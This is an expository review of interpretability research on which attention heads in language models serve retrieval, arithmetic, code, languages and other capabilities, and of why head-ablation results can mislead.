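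Patel and colleagues changed the test so that the needle was in one language, usually English, and the question and answer were in another. A head now scores when it attends to the word whose translation the model is writing. They call high-scoring heads *retrieval-transition heads*. In Qwen2.5-7B, only two of the top 15 heads on each test were the same for English, German or Swahili. Patel and colleagues conclude from this and from low correlations between the rankings that the two groups have different functions. But among the top 50, between 25 and 30 heads were on both lists, depending on the language, whereas two random sets of 50 from the model's 784 heads would share about three.

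They then masked 25 heads at a time and tested the models in one language at a time, so the tasks involved no translation. The table gives the averages across languages for Llama 3.1 8B. MGSM consists of maths word problems, and MMLU-ProX of multiple-choice reasoning questions. In MLQA, the model must find the answer in a passage.

| Heads masked | MGSM (accuracy) | MMLU-ProX (accuracy) | MLQA (F1 score) |
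|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 29.3 | 41.8 |
| Random | 52.0 | 25.5 | 42.8 |
| Retrieval | 38.9 | 12.1 | 37.0 |
| Retrieval-transition | 6.7 | 8.6 | 31.7 |

MLQA scores fell least, although MLQA is the closest of these tasks to what the heads were chosen for. Masking the retrieval heads removed about 12% of the normal MLQA score and 36% of the normal MGSM score. Masking the retrieval-transition heads removed 24% and 89%. On English maths problems alone, masking 25 retrieval-transition heads reduced accuracy from 73.2% to 3.6%. The way these heads were found might suggest that they matter for translation, but it gives no reason to test English arithmetic.

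This doesn't make them arithmetic heads, because most of the damage to mathematics seems to come from losing track of the problem or of the text, and little of it from mistakes in calculation. Patel and colleagues had another language model classify Qwen2.5-7B's failures on questions it normally answered correctly but got wrong with either set of heads masked. The two main categories were loss of coherence, such as repetition or nonsense, and retrieval failures, which were fluent answers that failed to use necessary information. On German multiple-choice questions, loss of coherence accounted for 64% of failures with the retrieval-transition heads masked and 13% with the retrieval heads masked. On English maths problems, 45 of 52 failures with the retrieval-transition heads masked were retrieval failures, and only one fell outside both categories. A human annotator agreed with the classification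 in 78% of a sample of 50, so the exact shares are uncertain.

### How the score changes the label

Both of these tests look at where a head attends and ignore what it writes. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, argue that this misses heads that use a passage without copying its words. A head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and raise the score of "Yuki", because the text connects the two. They therefore measure how much a head adds to the logit of the correct token *t* from each earlier position *j*:

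$$\phi_j = A_{ij}\; u_t^{\top}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

As before, $u_t$ is the direction that raises the score of *t*. If the needle has *m* tokens and the whole text has *n*, the head's score is

$$S = \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{m}{n-m} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j$$

averaged over the tokens of the answer. The second term removes heads that raise the correct token's score wherever they attend. In one of the paper's illustrations, head A puts 0.30 of its attention on "Eiffel Tower" but writes nothing that favours the answer, while head B puts only 0.08 there and contributes 1.3. A score based on attention would choose A, and the new score chooses B.

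The choice of scoring method had a large effect in Qwen3-8B. On questions that can't be answered by copying from the text, the model normally scored 0.401 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the correct answer. Ablating the 50 heads ranked highest by the new method reduced this to 0.000, while ablating the top 50 by Wu and colleagues' method reduced it to 0.292.

The new score wasn't always better. On a benchmark that requires combining facts from several paragraphs, the older method found heads whose removal did more damage in three of the six models. Gema and colleagues also ranked heads with activation patching, which measures their causal effect more directly. The top ten heads in this ranking included only two of the new score's top ten in Qwen3-8B and only three in Gemma-3-12B. They advise treating the selected heads as important collectively rather than individually. Changing the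 score may therefore change which heads count as "retrieval heads" and what happens when researchers remove them.

Gema and colleagues also tested capabilities that don't require retrieval from a text. These were matching cities to countries, answering popular factual questions, and solving short sums such as 47 + 23. They define a dissociation score as

$$\text{dissociation} = \frac{R_0 - R}{R_0} - \frac{P_0 - P}{P_0}$$

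where *R* is performance on retrieval, *P* is the average accuracy on the three other tasks, and the subscript 0 marks the values before ablation. A score of 1 means that retrieval has disappeared and the average on the other tasks hasn't changed. This is similar to selectivity, but it subtracts the average damage instead of the largest. Suppose the three tasks start with equal accuracy, and arithmetic then loses 60% of its accuracy while the other two lose nothing. If retrieval has disappeared, the dissociation score is 0.8, whereas subtracting the largest loss would give 0.4.

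The heads chosen by the new score had the highest peak dissociation in all six models, and average accuracy on the three tasks stayed close to normal. This appears to conflict with the finding that masking retrieval heads damages mathematics. But a sum such as 47 + 23 gives the model little to look back at, while a word problem requires it to find several numbers and keep track of intermediate results. Gema and colleagues also used a milder intervention, replacing each head's query with an average query only while the model was writing its answer. The heads could still attend to earlier tokens and produce output, so a secondary function that depends little on the current query may have survived.

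Their result is a dissociation in one direction, because they did not also select heads for arithmetic or factual recall and show that removing those spares retrieval. One possible explanation is that finding a fact among thousands of tokens is more fragile than answering a short question. They ruled out one version of this explanation by ablating heads that contribute strongly to the correct answer but draw on text outside the needle. Retrieval was almost unharmed.

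### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt come close to showing a double dissociation between induction heads and function-vector heads. They use two measures of how a model learns from context. Few-shot accuracy is the share of correct answers after ten worked examples. The *token-loss difference* is the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th, which shows how much better a model predicts when it has more text to draw on.

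They evaluated few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to identify the function-vector heads. They mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of a model's heads, excluding those that ranked in the top 2% on the other measure. Ablating the remaining induction heads did little damage to few-shot accuracy in larger models, but ablating the remaining function-vector heads still did significant damage. For the token-loss difference, ablating induction heads had a larger effect than ablating function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters.

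The few-shot accuracy half of this result is stronger than the token-loss half. The gap in accuracy grows with model size, while the gap in token-loss difference shrinks. The token-loss difference is also hard to interpret after an ablation. Olsson and colleagues, who used it to argue that induction heads drive in-context learning, found that removing most other heads seemed to improve in-context learning by this measure. They suggest that when removing a head makes ordinary prediction worse, in-context learning has more tokens left to help with. Suppose the loss is 4.0 at token 50 and 3.6 at token 500, a difference of 0.4. If an ablation raises these losses to 4.5 and 3.9, the difference grows to 0.6, even though the model is worse at both positions.

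Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through training in seven models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that became strong function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which then declined. No head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. These heads may perform induction only at an early stage, until they learn something more effective. Alternatively, they may still perform induction but score lower for it because their attention now serves other functions as well. Yin and Steinhardt see a problem with the second explanation, because removing function-vector heads without significant induction scores still hurts few-shot accuracy. This result doesn't rule out the second explanation, because they excluded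 only the top 2% of induction heads, and function-vector heads below that cut-off still tend to score high for induction. Many of the remaining heads could therefore perform some induction on ordinary text.

### Heads for one language

If some heads serve only one language, developers could remove those for languages they don't need. Patel and colleagues looked for retrieval heads in English, Chinese, German, Swahili and Afrikaans. In Qwen2.5-7B, 57.6% of the retrieval heads qualified in all five languages and 13.3% in only one. In the smaller Phi-3.5, the shares were 41.5% and 25.9%. But they tested each language's heads only in that language, so the results don't show whether removing the German heads would harm performance in English.

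In *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, Naufil (2026) tested a compressed version of Aya-23-8B, a model trained on 23 languages, by masking the 384 heads in its last 12 layers one at a time. After each masking, the model answered the same 500 questions in English and in Hindi, and GPT-3.5 judged the answers. Some heads affected only the English answers, some only the Hindi answers, some both and some neither.

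If these differences are real, they amount to a double dissociation between English and Hindi. But with 384 heads and 500 questions per language, some heads will seem to matter for only one language by chance. A changed answer can also be weak evidence of a head's function, as one of Naufil's examples shows. The model correctly answered that insoluble uranium compounds pose the greater risk, but masking any one of eight heads, spread over seven layers, changed its answer to soluble compounds. It is unlikely that each of these heads has a function concerned with uranium. The model was probably already close to giving the wrong answer, so many small disturbances could change its answer.

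A head that affected only English might also help with French or German, which Naufil didn't test. He suggests that some of the heads with no effect in either language may serve another language, such as Japanese, or may be backups that become active only when others are missing. If such backups exist, a developer who masks heads one at a time can't predict the effect of removing all the Hindi heads together.

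## Searches for heads that serve only one capability

Testing heads one at a time, as Naufil did, also takes as many evaluations as there are heads. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, remove heads in random groups and then calculate which ones mattered. They find sets of five heads whose removal severely damages one capability but barely changes the model's average score on general benchmarks. This is the strongest evidence so far that ablation can target a single capability.

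### Removing heads in random groups

The search has four steps:

1. Choose a small test of the capability, such as 100 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths word problems.
2. Zero a random set of heads, usually 1% to 5% of the model, and record the accuracy. Repeat this 100 to 200 times, so that each head is missing from about the same number of runs.
3. Use a regression to estimate how much each head's absence changes accuracy.
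4. Zero the five heads with the most harmful estimated absence, and test the model on the full benchmark and on general benchmarks.

Suppose a model scores 80% with all its heads, 50% without heads A and B, 80% without A and C, and 50% without B and D. The simplest explanation is that removing B lowers the score by 30 points and removing the others has no effect, although nobody removed B alone.

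With *M* runs and *N* heads, the regression finds the effects $x_j$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{N}\Phi_{ij}\,x_j\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{N}|x_j|$$

Here $y_i$ is the accuracy in run *i*, $\beta_0$ is the accuracy with no heads removed, and $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 if head *j* was removed in run *i* and 0 otherwise. To find maths heads in Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers used 100 runs for 1,024 heads, so many different sets of effects would fit the data equally well. The last term, which makes this a *Lasso* regression, penalises the total size of the effects and sets most of them to zero.

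The method assumes that only a few heads matter much for a given capability (sparsity) and that the damage from removing several heads is roughly the sum of the damage from removing each one (additivity). Additivity fails if two heads can stand in for each other, because removing either one alone does no damage but removing both does a lot. The search would probably miss such a pair. In Llama 3.1 8B, each head was removed in about two of the 100 runs, so the chance that two particular heads were ever removed together was only about 4%.

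The method still finds sets of heads that affect performance. After 100 evaluations, it found five heads whose removal lowered Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K score by 48.4 points. A greedy search removes the head whose loss lowers the score most, then tests all the others again. It needed 5,120 evaluations to find five heads whose removal lowered the score by 55.4 points.

The ranking within a set is less reliable. If the ranking were accurate and the effects added up, removing each further head would lower performance by less than the one before. Removing the five maths heads in turn lowered performance by 28.1, 2.6, 3.1, 5.8 and 8.8 points, although Bair and colleagues describe their results as showing smaller drops with each head. For swearing, removing the fifth head restored some of the lost ability.

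### Maths, code, swearing and rhyming

The table shows scores before and after the researchers zeroed the top five heads for each capability. The scores are averages over repeated runs, with the standard deviation in brackets. MBPP is a set of short programming problems. The swearing score is the number of swear words a model writes, as a percentage of the number it wrote before the heads were zeroed.

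| Model | Maths (GSM8K) | Code (MBPP) | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.9 → 10.1 (6.7) | 32.2 → 25.3 (1.1) | 100 → 27.0 (25) | 41.6 → 8.9 (7.7) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.7 → 24.8 (6.5) | 46.2 → 35.8 (5.9) | 100 → 64.0 (16.0) | 67.3 → 47.2 (16.3) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.5 → 37.8 (6.8) | 58.4 → 46.7 (3.8) | 100 → 20.0 (6.0) | 65.5 → 47.2 (4.5) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5 → 31.9 (9.4) | 53.6 → 4.6 (3.6) | 100 → 78.2 (7.2) | 29.2 → 11.8 (1.4) |
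| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.6 → 22.1 (4.4) | 37.6 → 2.7 (4.1) | 100 → 38.8 (24.2) | 38.9 → 11.2 (10.4) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.8 → 22.5 (4.5) | 36.0 → 0.0 (0.0) | 100 → 67.4 (24.5) | 56.6 → 26.5 (10.6) |

The maths results are the most convincing. Removing five heads from Qwen2.5-7B lowered its GSM8K score by 60.5 points but its average on four general benchmarks by only 1.0. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by only about 6%. Mean ablation of the maths heads lowered it by 36.3 points, nearly as much as zeroing them (40.6), so the loss isn't just an effect of the unusual zero vector. Removing the heads found with GSM8K also lowered this model's score on Arithmetic, a benchmark of short sums, by 60.2 points. In Llama 3.2 1B, however, removing the GSM8K heads lowered the Arithmetic score by only 2.0 points, so that model's heads are better described as heads for word problems.

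Two heads in Llama 3.1 8B, L15H13 and L16H21, appear on every list of maths heads, whichever search method or maths dataset the researchers used. If the researchers removed the heads in the order listed, these two account for about 70% of the 48.4-point loss. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) had already studied heads with the same numbers in the closely related Llama 3 8B. When that model is about to answer a short sum, L16H21 attends to the first number and L15H13 to the second. *All for One* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by removing nearly 60 of the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16 of a simplified version of the model, which preserved 95% accuracy. So the statistical search found heads that plausibly serve arithmetic by fetching the numbers. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* also found that L2H2 attends to the operator, but that head is on none of the lists of maths heads.

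The results for the other capabilities are less consistent. Removing the code heads lowered the Llama models' MBPP scores by only about a fifth, but lowered the Qwen models' scores by at least nine-tenths. Four search methods each produced a list of code heads for Llama 3.1 8B. The lists contain 16 different heads in total, and only one, L24H31, is on all four. The model clearly has heads that matter for code, but the searches don't identify a unique set of five.

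The swearing test has only 12 prompts, and the researchers used six of them to choose the heads. It scores answers only by counting swear words, and many of the prompts ask for a list of words to avoid or filter out, so a model that refused or wrote a shorter list would get a low score without having lost any vocabulary. Some of the other scores may also depend on how a model presents its answers. Before any ablation, Qwen2.5-14B scored lower than the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B on both maths and code, which is hard to explain by ability alone.

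### What the general benchmarks can hide

Bair and colleagues measure general ability as the average score on four benchmarks: HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), ARC Challenge (school science), and MMLU (knowledge of many academic subjects).

The average hides a larger loss for the rhyming heads in Qwen2.5-7B. Removing them lowered it by 3.6 points, but HellaSwag fell by 9.9 while MMLU fell by 1.3. The damage varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.0 points on HellaSwag. The code heads of the same model show a similar pattern. Selectivity as defined earlier subtracts the largest loss:

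| Heads removed from Qwen2.5-7B | Loss on target | Average general loss | Largest general loss | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 60.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 58.7 |
| Code | 34.9 | 3.7 | 9.1 | 25.8 |
| Rhyming | 27.7 | 3.6 | 9.9 | 17.8 |

The maths heads still look highly selective. This fits the clean selectivity that Quirke found in 13 of 18 cases.

But the four general benchmarks don't include the capabilities most likely to share heads with the target. Writing a program and solving a word problem both require a model to keep track of quantities and carry out steps in order, so code is an obvious test for maths heads. For all six models, Bair and colleagues' detailed results report the maths heads' effects only on maths and the general benchmarks, and the code heads' effects only on code and the general benchmarks. Testing heads on related capabilities can reveal overlap. When Ma and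 colleagues cross-masked retrieval and recall, they found that the retrieval heads of Llama 3.1 8B also mattered for recall.

The maths and code lists for Llama 3.1 8B have no heads in common, but removing the maths heads could still harm the model's coding. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) ranked heads by their importance for naming an object in an image and for locating it. The top heads for the two tasks overlapped little. Removing the top naming heads still greatly reduced the model's accuracy at locating objects, while removing unimportant heads reduced it only slightly.

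### Universal heads

Bair and colleagues also kept finding a few heads that mattered for many capabilities at once, which they call *universal heads*. They excluded these from the lists of task-specific heads and studied them separately. The largest losses came from zeroing L1H29 in Llama 3.1 8B, which lowered scores by 81.3 points on maths, 63.4 on code and 37.9 on the general benchmarks, each averaged over several datasets.

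The model's failures went beyond extra mistakes in its sums or programs. On GSM8K it often repeated one sentence of its reasoning, and on MBPP it always wrote a function that checks whether a number is prime. On HumanEval, another programming benchmark, it produced only repeated punctuation. Bair and colleagues conclude that universal heads support basic processing needed for coherent text. All of these heads are in the first two layers, so almost all of the model's processing comes after them.

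But even these heads don't affect everything, as their results on individual benchmarks show:

| Head removed from Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic | HumanEval | HellaSwag | MMLU | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (score) | 85.3 | 68.3 | 79.3 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
| L0H31 (change) | −2.6 | −68.3 | −32.4 | −4.4 | −0.9 |
| L1H29 (change) | −85.3 | −68.3 | −49.3 | −44.8 | +0.8 |
| L1H31 (change) | −85.3 | −68.3 | −47.8 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

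Removing any of the three heads had little effect on rhyming, and removing L1H31 had almost none on MMLU. Removing L0H31 reduced the HumanEval score to zero, but it also lowered the HellaSwag score by 32.4 points, so the head does not serve only code. If the researchers had tested it only on HumanEval, Arithmetic, MMLU and rhyming, it would have looked like an excellent code head, with a selectivity of 63.9, because its removal lowered the other three scores by at most 4.4 points.

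Excluding the universal heads is reasonable if the aim is to find heads that can be removed safely, but it makes the model look more modular than it is. Bair and colleagues write that their method doesn't explicitly look for heads that affect only one task. This is true of the regression, but they left the heads with the broadest effects out of the final lists. They found only three universal heads in Llama 3.1 8B, but removing those three reduced performance on maths or code more than removing most sets of five task-specific heads.

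### One head behind WMDP and MMLU

In another search, the researchers looked for heads that hold dangerous knowledge, using WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark that tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone cause harm. In Llama 3.2 1B, zeroing one head, L0H22, reduced the biology score from 56.5% to 26.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The same head mattered for chemistry and cybersecurity, and zeroing it also lowered the MMLU score from 45.9% to 24.6%. In Llama 3.2 3B, zeroing either L0H14 or L0H16 alone has this effect.

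L0H22 therefore isn't a head for dangerous knowledge, since MMLU covers mostly harmless subjects. Bair and colleagues call heads like this "knowledge-based multiple choice heads". But removing L0H22 barely changed the score on ARC Challenge, which also has multiple-choice questions about science. The format may explain this. Common versions of MMLU and WMDP require the model to give the letter of the right option, while common versions of ARC Challenge compare the full text of the possible answers. The head may help the model choose a letter, in which case the knowledge could remain after the head is removed. A developer who relied on WMDP might then conclude that the model had become safe, even though it could still answer the same questions in its own words.

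These heads had other effects too. Removing L0H14 from the 3B model raised its swearing score by 39.8 points. L0H16 is also on the published list of code heads for that model, although removing it alone lowered MMLU by 35.9 points and MBPP by only 2.2. This is difficult to reconcile with the finding that removing the code heads lowered MMLU by only about one point. The published lists contain at least one mistake. The WMDP heads listed for the 3B model are the same as those for the 8B model and include heads in layer 31, but the 3B model has only 28 layers.

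### Whether larger models have more specialised heads

Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models localise capabilities more strongly, perhaps because they have enough heads for each to specialise. But Kadem and Zheng write that heads seem to become more polysemantic as models grow, with each head serving more functions. If Kadem and Zheng are right, capability-specific ablation will become harder in larger models, where people most want to use it.

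The evidence for stronger localisation in larger models is mixed. Removing the maths heads lowered GSM8K scores by 22.8, 40.9 and 40.7 points in the Llama models, from smallest to largest, and by 31.6, 60.5 and 23.3 points in the Qwen models. A small model that starts with a low score can't lose many points, so the share of the original score lost is a fairer comparison. That share falls with size in the Llama models, from 69% to 62% to 52%, and is 50%, 73% and 51% in the Qwen models. Five heads are a smaller part of a larger model, so the same loss is somewhat stronger evidence of localisation there. But WMDP shows the opposite trend. Removing one head reduced the biology score to chance in the 1B and 3B models, while removing five heads chosen for biology from the 8B model lowered it only from 72.5% to 72.0%.

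Kadem and Zheng give no measurements for their claim, and the only multi-purpose head they discuss at that point is head 1.4 in a four-layer model. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) provides some supporting data and reports that heads with several selectivities are common in larger models. It found 11 heads selective for induction in Pythia 410M, compared with six in a model with 124 million parameters. The best head in the larger model was much less selective, with a selectivity ratio of 203× compared with 681×. Induction was therefore spread over more heads, each less specialised. But both models are tiny by current standards, and two models can't establish a trend. In Elhelo and Geva's survey, by contrast, the share of heads with relations from several categories was lower in the larger models.

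These claims also concern different quantities. Localisation is how much a capability depends on a few heads, while polysemanticity is how many functions each head has. Both could increase with scale. A large model might rely on five heads for maths and also use those heads for many other purposes.

### Passing the screen with a second function

The follow-up by the same research group, *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, has a simple mathematical model that illustrates this difference. The model has one attention layer with three heads, and it has to learn three features. The researchers prove that training from small random weights concentrates each feature in a single head, but chance decides which head that is. Each feature is equally likely to end up in any of the three, independently of the others. The probability that all three end up in different heads is therefore

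$$1 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{2}{9}$$

In the other seven-ninths of cases, at least one head carries two or three features. A search would find exactly one head for each feature, but removing that head would often remove another feature too. The model is much simpler than a language model, and the researchers supply the features in advance. The model shows only that a capability can depend on a single head that also serves other capabilities.

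Bair and colleagues' search starts with a capability and finds the heads it needs, so it can't show what else those heads do. For example, none of the four general benchmarks or the tests of maths, code, swearing and rhyming is designed to measure acronyms. A head like the successor head L12H0 could therefore lose its entire contribution to acronyms without visibly changing these scores. Even when a benchmark does involve a head's second function, other heads may compensate for the loss, or the model may still rank the right option first, but by a smaller margin.

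The published lists contain some candidates for multi-purpose heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, L0H25 is among the top five for both maths and rhyming. In Llama 3.1 8B, L14H12 is among the top five for both swearing and rhyming, and *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* includes the head with the same number in its circuits for addition and subtraction in Llama 3 8B. Some of these appearances may be noise, because the lower places on the lists change from one search to another. Studying L14H12 on ordinary text could show directly whether it has several functions or one that all these tasks use.

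## Why damage to a second capability does not prove a second function

Suppose we remove one of the heads on a model's arithmetic list, and the model also gets worse at writing code. Kadem and Zheng give the usual reasoning behind ablation: if removing a head degrades performance, the head must have been contributing to it. Even if this is true, it doesn't tell us what the head contributed. The head may have a separate function for code, but at least five other explanations fit the same benchmark scores.

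### Both capabilities need the same step

A head with a single function can serve two capabilities if both need what it does. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that help two small models, Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M, work out the sense of an ambiguous word. For example, "lamb" means food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". Using 504 pairs of such sentences, they checked how well the distance between a model's two vectors for the ambiguous word predicted people's ratings of how related its two uses were. They then looked for heads that attend from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning (the cue).

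In the 14M model, head 2 in layer 3 gave the cue 76% of its attention on average, as a word-sense head might. But the cue always came immediately before the noun, so a head that attends to the previous token on any text would have done the same. When Rivière and Trott changed the sentences to the form "friendly sort of lamb", this head attended mainly to "of", while head 1 in the same layer still attended to "friendly". Head 1 isn't a general word-sense head either, because mostly different heads attended to the cue when it was a verb ("swung the bat") or the subject of the sentence ("The pond was drained").

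Both heads matter for word senses. Rivière and Trott set the query and key weights in both heads to zero, which stops a head from choosing tokens by their content but leaves its OV circuit in place. At the end of training, the 14M model could explain only 0.15 of the variation in people's ratings. Zeroing the weights lowered that share by about 0.03 more than doing the same to two other heads in the layer. Head 2's attention to the previous token could explain both this loss and damage to a capability such as repeating earlier text, so seeing both would not prove that head 2 has two functions.

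To tell these explanations apart, we need inputs on which the simple step and the supposed second function lead to different behaviour, such as sentences where the cue has moved. The test is incomplete here. Head 2 attended to cues significantly more than to previous tokens in general, so "attend to the previous token" does not fully describe it. Rivière and Trott also measured the effect of disabling the heads only on the original sentences, because they had no human ratings for the others.

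L16H21 and L15H13, the heads that fetch the numbers for short sums in Llama 3 8B, may be a more important example. Quirke tested the instruction-tuned version of this model, and his search ranked L16H21 first for clock times and L15H13 fifth for dates. Zeroing L15H13 alone worsened performance by 0.787 nats on dates and 0.723 nats on another task. Fetching a number from the question could explain all of these results, although nobody has tested that explanation by varying where the numbers appear.

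### One capability depends on the result of the other

When two capabilities share a step, both use the head's output directly. In other cases, capability Y needs the result of capability X. This may be why masking retrieval heads ruined later steps in Ma and colleagues' experiments. If the model writes down its intermediate results, we can test this by supplying the correct result of X while the head is still removed. If Y recovers, the head was needed only for X.

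The test is harder when the dependence lies within a single pass through the model, where there is no written result to correct. McGrath and colleagues define an *indirect effect* that helps here by isolating the part of the damage that travels through other components. To measure it, we keep a component's own output at its normal value but give all later components the values they would have had if we had ablated that component.

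Suppose removing a head that contributes to capability X also lowers the log-probability of the right answer to a question that tests capability Y, by 1.0 nats. To measure how much of this damage comes through X, we can remove the head again while holding the components that carry the result of X at their normal values. If the drop shrinks to 0.1 nats, then 0.9 nats of the damage to Y came through X. If it stays near 1.0 nats, the head contributes to Y by another route.

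This explanation is especially plausible for heads in early layers. In the 7-billion-parameter model that McGrath and colleagues studied, ablating early layers had large total effects on the answer but almost no direct effect, because nearly everything these layers contributed passed through later ones.

### The head supports the model's general operation

A head may also do something that almost every capability needs. For example, a head that finds no match can attend to the first token with little effect, but only if that token's vector attracts attention and gives the head little to copy. An early head could help give the first token these properties. Removing that early head would make later heads attend to ordinary tokens instead and add unneeded information to the residual stream, whatever the text was about. This might explain some universal heads, but other kinds of basic processing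 could produce the same pattern.

Quirke's search for arithmetic heads in Mistral-7B shows how a head can misleadingly appear specific to one task. Removing L0H29 damaged arithmetic by 0.877 nats, by far the most of the five heads on the list, but it also damaged another task by 0.876 nats. Removing all five heads damaged arithmetic by 0.951 nats and another task by 0.953 nats, so the set wasn't selective for arithmetic. The search does not show whether parked attention is involved.

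We can test for general support by measuring how much ablating the head damages performance on ordinary text that requires neither capability. If that damage is about as large as the damage to Y, we have no reason to think the head has a specific function for Y. We can also check whether later heads stop attending to the first token after the ablation. A head could have both a general function and a specific one, in which case ablating it should damage Y clearly more than unrelated text.

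### Zeroing the head disturbs later layers

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) warn that ablation can put a model in unusual states it never learned to handle, so some of the damage may be unrelated to what the head normally does.

One possible cause of the damage is normalisation (LayerNorm). Transformers divide the residual stream by a measure of its size before passing it to the next block or to the unembedding. If removing a head shrinks the stream, normalisation scales up everything left in it, including contributions unrelated to the head. Rushing and Nanda tested a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where it most helped the correct answer. Removing the head shrank the stream on 100% of these tokens with zero ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 90.66% with resample ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation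 sometimes raised the correct token's score, even though the head itself had been raising it. Rescaling must have been the cause, because only the final normalisation comes after the last attention layer in this model.

Zero is also not a neutral value. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, compare a component's activation on a statement, $a$, with its activation $a'$ on a partner statement that has the opposite truth value. If an ablation sets the activation to *v*, its dose is

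$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

The dose is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the activation is neutral between the two answers, and −1 when it has the partner's value. Suppose a component has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on the false version, so the neutral value is 2. On the true statement, setting the activation to zero gives a dose of −2, so later layers receive a signal for "false" twice as strong as the false statement would give. On the false statement, the dose is +2, which doubles the correct signal. This ablation would lower accuracy on a benchmark where most answers are "true" and might raise it where most are "false", although the component does the same thing in both.

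Damage to Y that is an artifact of zeroing should shrink when we repeat the experiment with mean or resample ablation. Bair and colleagues did this for the maths heads of Llama 3.1 8B, and most of the loss on maths remained. The damage to other capabilities needs the same check. Mean ablation can also hide real damage, because it preserves anything the head writes equally on all the inputs used for the average. If we average over Y questions only, the ablated head may still supply output that Y depends on. Averaging over varied text is safer.

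### The model loses the format of the answer

Removing a head may make it harder for a model to express an answer it can still work out. This may be true of L0H22 in Llama 3.2 1B, whose removal reduces scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks to chance. Quirke found another possible example in Qwen2.5-7B. Zeroing L23H12 worsened arithmetic performance by 0.258 nats and no other task by more than 0.088, so it looked like an arithmetic head. But restoring its normal output only at the positions where the model gives its answer repaired all of the damage, while restoring it throughout the question repaired 2%.

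L23H12 is therefore needed when the model produces the answer, and it doesn't seem to be specific to arithmetic. When Quirke checked the model's answers, zeroing this head turned 9.2% of its arithmetic answers from right to wrong, compared with up to 10.0% on another task. Most of the damage outside arithmetic was on clock times, which also have numbers as answers. For all five "arithmetic" heads together, the figures were 10.0% and 17.5%. The same five heads had looked cleanly selective when Quirke measured log-probabilities (0.364 nats against 0.051).

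A similar explanation might apply to L14H12, which appeared on the lists for both swearing and rhyming in Llama 3.1 8B. In the earlier Llama 3 8B, Quirke found the head with the same number among the top five for questions about digits, such as whether a number is odd. Restoring its output at the answer positions repaired all the damage, while restoring it in the question repaired a tenth of it. Questions about digits, swearing and rhyming all require the model to choose a suitable word for its answer, though they have little else in common.

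Researchers can test this by asking for the same knowledge in another form, such as free text instead of a letter, or "fifteen" instead of "15". If Y recovers, the head affected the format, but if Y remains damaged in every format, this explanation fails. They should check written answers as well as log-probabilities, since the two gave opposite results for Qwen's arithmetic heads.

### When later layers hide a second function

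An ablation can also miss a second function. Other components may respond to the loss of a head in a way that preserves the answer, which researchers call *self-repair*. Rushing and Nanda define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE$$

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's final score, and Δ*DE* is the change in the amount the head itself adds to that score.

Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the score of the right answer on sums and 0.8 on acronyms. When we remove it, nothing compensates on sums, so the score falls by 1.0. On acronyms, a later head adds 0.4 more than before, and another head that had been lowering the score by 0.5 now lowers it by only 0.2. These changes restore 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 of the lost score, which is called self-repair, so the score falls by only 0.1. An experimenter who saw losses of 1.0 and 0.1 would call this a sums head, although it contributes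 nearly as much to acronyms.

Self-repair is common but rarely complete. In the factual recall experiments of McGrath and colleagues, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score when the ablated layer was near the middle of the model. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens in Pythia-1B, and found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several models. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the answer's score was higher than before the ablation. They also note, without a systematic test, that self-repair doesn't seem to compensate for ablating previous-token and induction heads.

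Normalisation causes part of this. For a head in the last layer with no other component after it, Rushing and Nanda show that

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

where *S* and *S′* are the sizes of the final vector before and after the ablation. If the correct token's score is 15, the head adds 0.5 of that, and the vector shrinks so that *S*/*S′* is 1.02, the change is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. Rescaling by 2% has hidden more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, but they treat this figure as a rough guide.

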